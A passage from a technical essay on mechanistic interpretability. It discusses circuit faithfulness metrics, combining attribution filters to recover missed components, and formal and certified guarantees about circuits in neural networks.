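Here *m* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the other prompt. A value of 1 means that *m* is the same for the circuit as for the full model. The benchmark repeats this measurement for circuits of many sizes and plots the values as a curve. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

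A method can improve its CPR by missing components, even though the same omission worsens its CMD. For example, a circuit that leaves out the heads that suppress the right answer might reach a faithfulness of 1.4. The extra 0.4 raises its CPR but counts as an error in CMD.

Matryoshka attribution, the learned ranking from Arora and colleagues, has the highest CPR. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares it with a newer method, JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of model and task, and attributes most of Matryoshka's higher CPR to overshoot. The summed scores in that comparison give an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka. Both methods rank whole heads and MLPs. In Mueller and colleagues' original results, the best older method that ranks whole heads and MLPs averaged about 0.30, while integrated gradients applied to single connections averaged about 0.07, since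 a circuit of connections can be much sparser. Methods that rank connections therefore still have the lowest CMD, and comparing the leading methods requires checking both the measure and the size of the parts they rank.

On one summary measure of faithfulness, JuntaLearner also beat a ranking of components by their exact individual effects. So testing every component alone is not always the best way to choose a set.

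Neither measure is a substitute for recall, because a circuit can be perfectly faithful without its backup heads.

### Combining filters

Filters that fail for different reasons should miss different components. If two filters each have a recall of 70 per cent and their misses are unrelated, a shortlist with everything that either selects has a recall of

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

If two filters each have 70 per cent recall and miss the same components, their combined recall is still 70 per cent. An attention filter and a gradient filter are therefore a more promising pair than two gradient filters, which are more likely to miss the same components.

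Most published combinations average similar scores instead. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), by Mondorf and colleagues, averages the scores from three gradient methods and a learned mask that starts from gradient scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, reports that, compared with integrated gradients along the inputs, this raised CPR on the naming task from 1.85 to 2.43 in GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen-2.5. On multiple-choice questions, CPR rose only from 1.16 to 1.19. The combination covered only these three cases and had the best CMD in one of them.

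Averaging reduces noise, but it can't recover a component that all the gradient methods underrate, and it lowers the rank of one that only a single method finds. The important OLMoE head with almost no induction pattern, for example, stood out only on the duplicate-token pattern. Mondorf's team tried taking the highest score from any method and found that averaging worked better, but they were using MIB, which favours small circuits that preserve the behaviour. False positives do little harm in a shortlist that will go through a causal test, so it makes more sense there to include every component that any filter ranks highly. Researchers could also use Zhang and Wang's reliability score to add rejected components whose gradient estimates look doubtful.

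Two filters also allow a rough count of what both missed, by a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = (important heads found by A × important heads found by B) / important heads found by both

In the earlier example of a model with 40 important heads, filter A found 20. If filter B finds 16, including 8 of A's, the estimate is 20 × 16 / 8 = 40, which is correct. Together the filters have found 28 heads, so 12 remain. But the estimate assumes that the filters are independent. If they tend to find the same heads and share 14, the estimate falls to about 23. The researcher, who has found 22, would conclude that only one is missing when 18 are.

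### What formal guarantees cover

Two studies from 2026 offer mathematical guarantees about circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software, which proves that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a region. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use the software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance for any input in that region.

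One version of the proof can bound how much missed components matter. For a given image, it lets everything outside the circuit take the values it would have on any image in the region. If the circuit's output stays within the tolerance, the components outside it can't matter much in those conditions, even jointly, so the proof doesn't depend on their effects being additive. But the region includes only small changes to the given images, so a component outside the circuit could still matter for a very different image.

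The proofs also take a lot of computation. For small image classifiers, proving that a circuit matched the network on every image in the region took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for ordinary sampling. The circuits from sampling were slightly smaller, but they passed the same test in only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of cases. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification doesn't yet work for the largest models.

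They also guarantee several kinds of minimality, meaning that a circuit has no unnecessary parts, and this can conflict with finding everything. Their toy network has two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and combines six parts by XOR, so equal parts cancel in pairs:

output = *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) ⊕ 0 = *x*₂

Removing any one of the first five parts changes the output for some inputs, so all five matter in an ablation test. But the first part computes *x*₂ on its own, so the smallest faithful circuit leaves out the other four.

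Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something different, that a circuit won't change if the researcher slightly changes the examples. They run an existing search method on 1,000 random subsamples of the data. By default, a component is "certified in" if more than 95 per cent of the runs select it and "certified out" if more than 95 per cent reject it. The rest are undecided, and the circuit leaves them out. With 99.9 per cent confidence, no certified decision would change after up to *r* additions, deletions or substitutions:

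*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log(*d*), rounded down

*τ* is the required share of runs and *d* is the chance of dropping each example. The defaults for images, *τ* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.6, give *r* = 1. Reaching the largest *r* in the paper, 59, at the same *τ* would require dropping about 99 per cent of the examples in each run.

The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search, and it works with language models. But it certifies that the search is consistent, not that it is correct. If a gradient score underrates a head on every subsample, the procedure will certify that the head should be left out. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete.

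Their accuracy results don't show that the circuits are complete either. On one set of difficult images, circuits for single classes scored 94 per cent, while the full model scored 7. A circuit that reproduced everything the model does would also have scored 7 per cent. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so one that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The undecided components may be the most useful output for finding what was missed, because they are obvious candidates for a causal test.

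### What a paper should report about its rejects

Lin and Liu's disclosure proposal would require authors to say why they believe the rejected components don't matter. Readers could judge that claim if papers reported:

- how many components the filter rejected in each layer, where the cut-off was, and which kinds of component it never scored;
- how many randomly chosen rejects the researchers tested, how many had effects above the threshold, and the largest effect they found;
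- the result of every random control set, not just the average, and whether the sets could include shortlisted components;
- an upper limit on the largest missed effect, with its confidence level and any assumption that effects add up;
- whether they tested rejects in groups, and whether they tested any after ablating the shortlist;
- how they checked that each intervention changed only the component it was meant to change.
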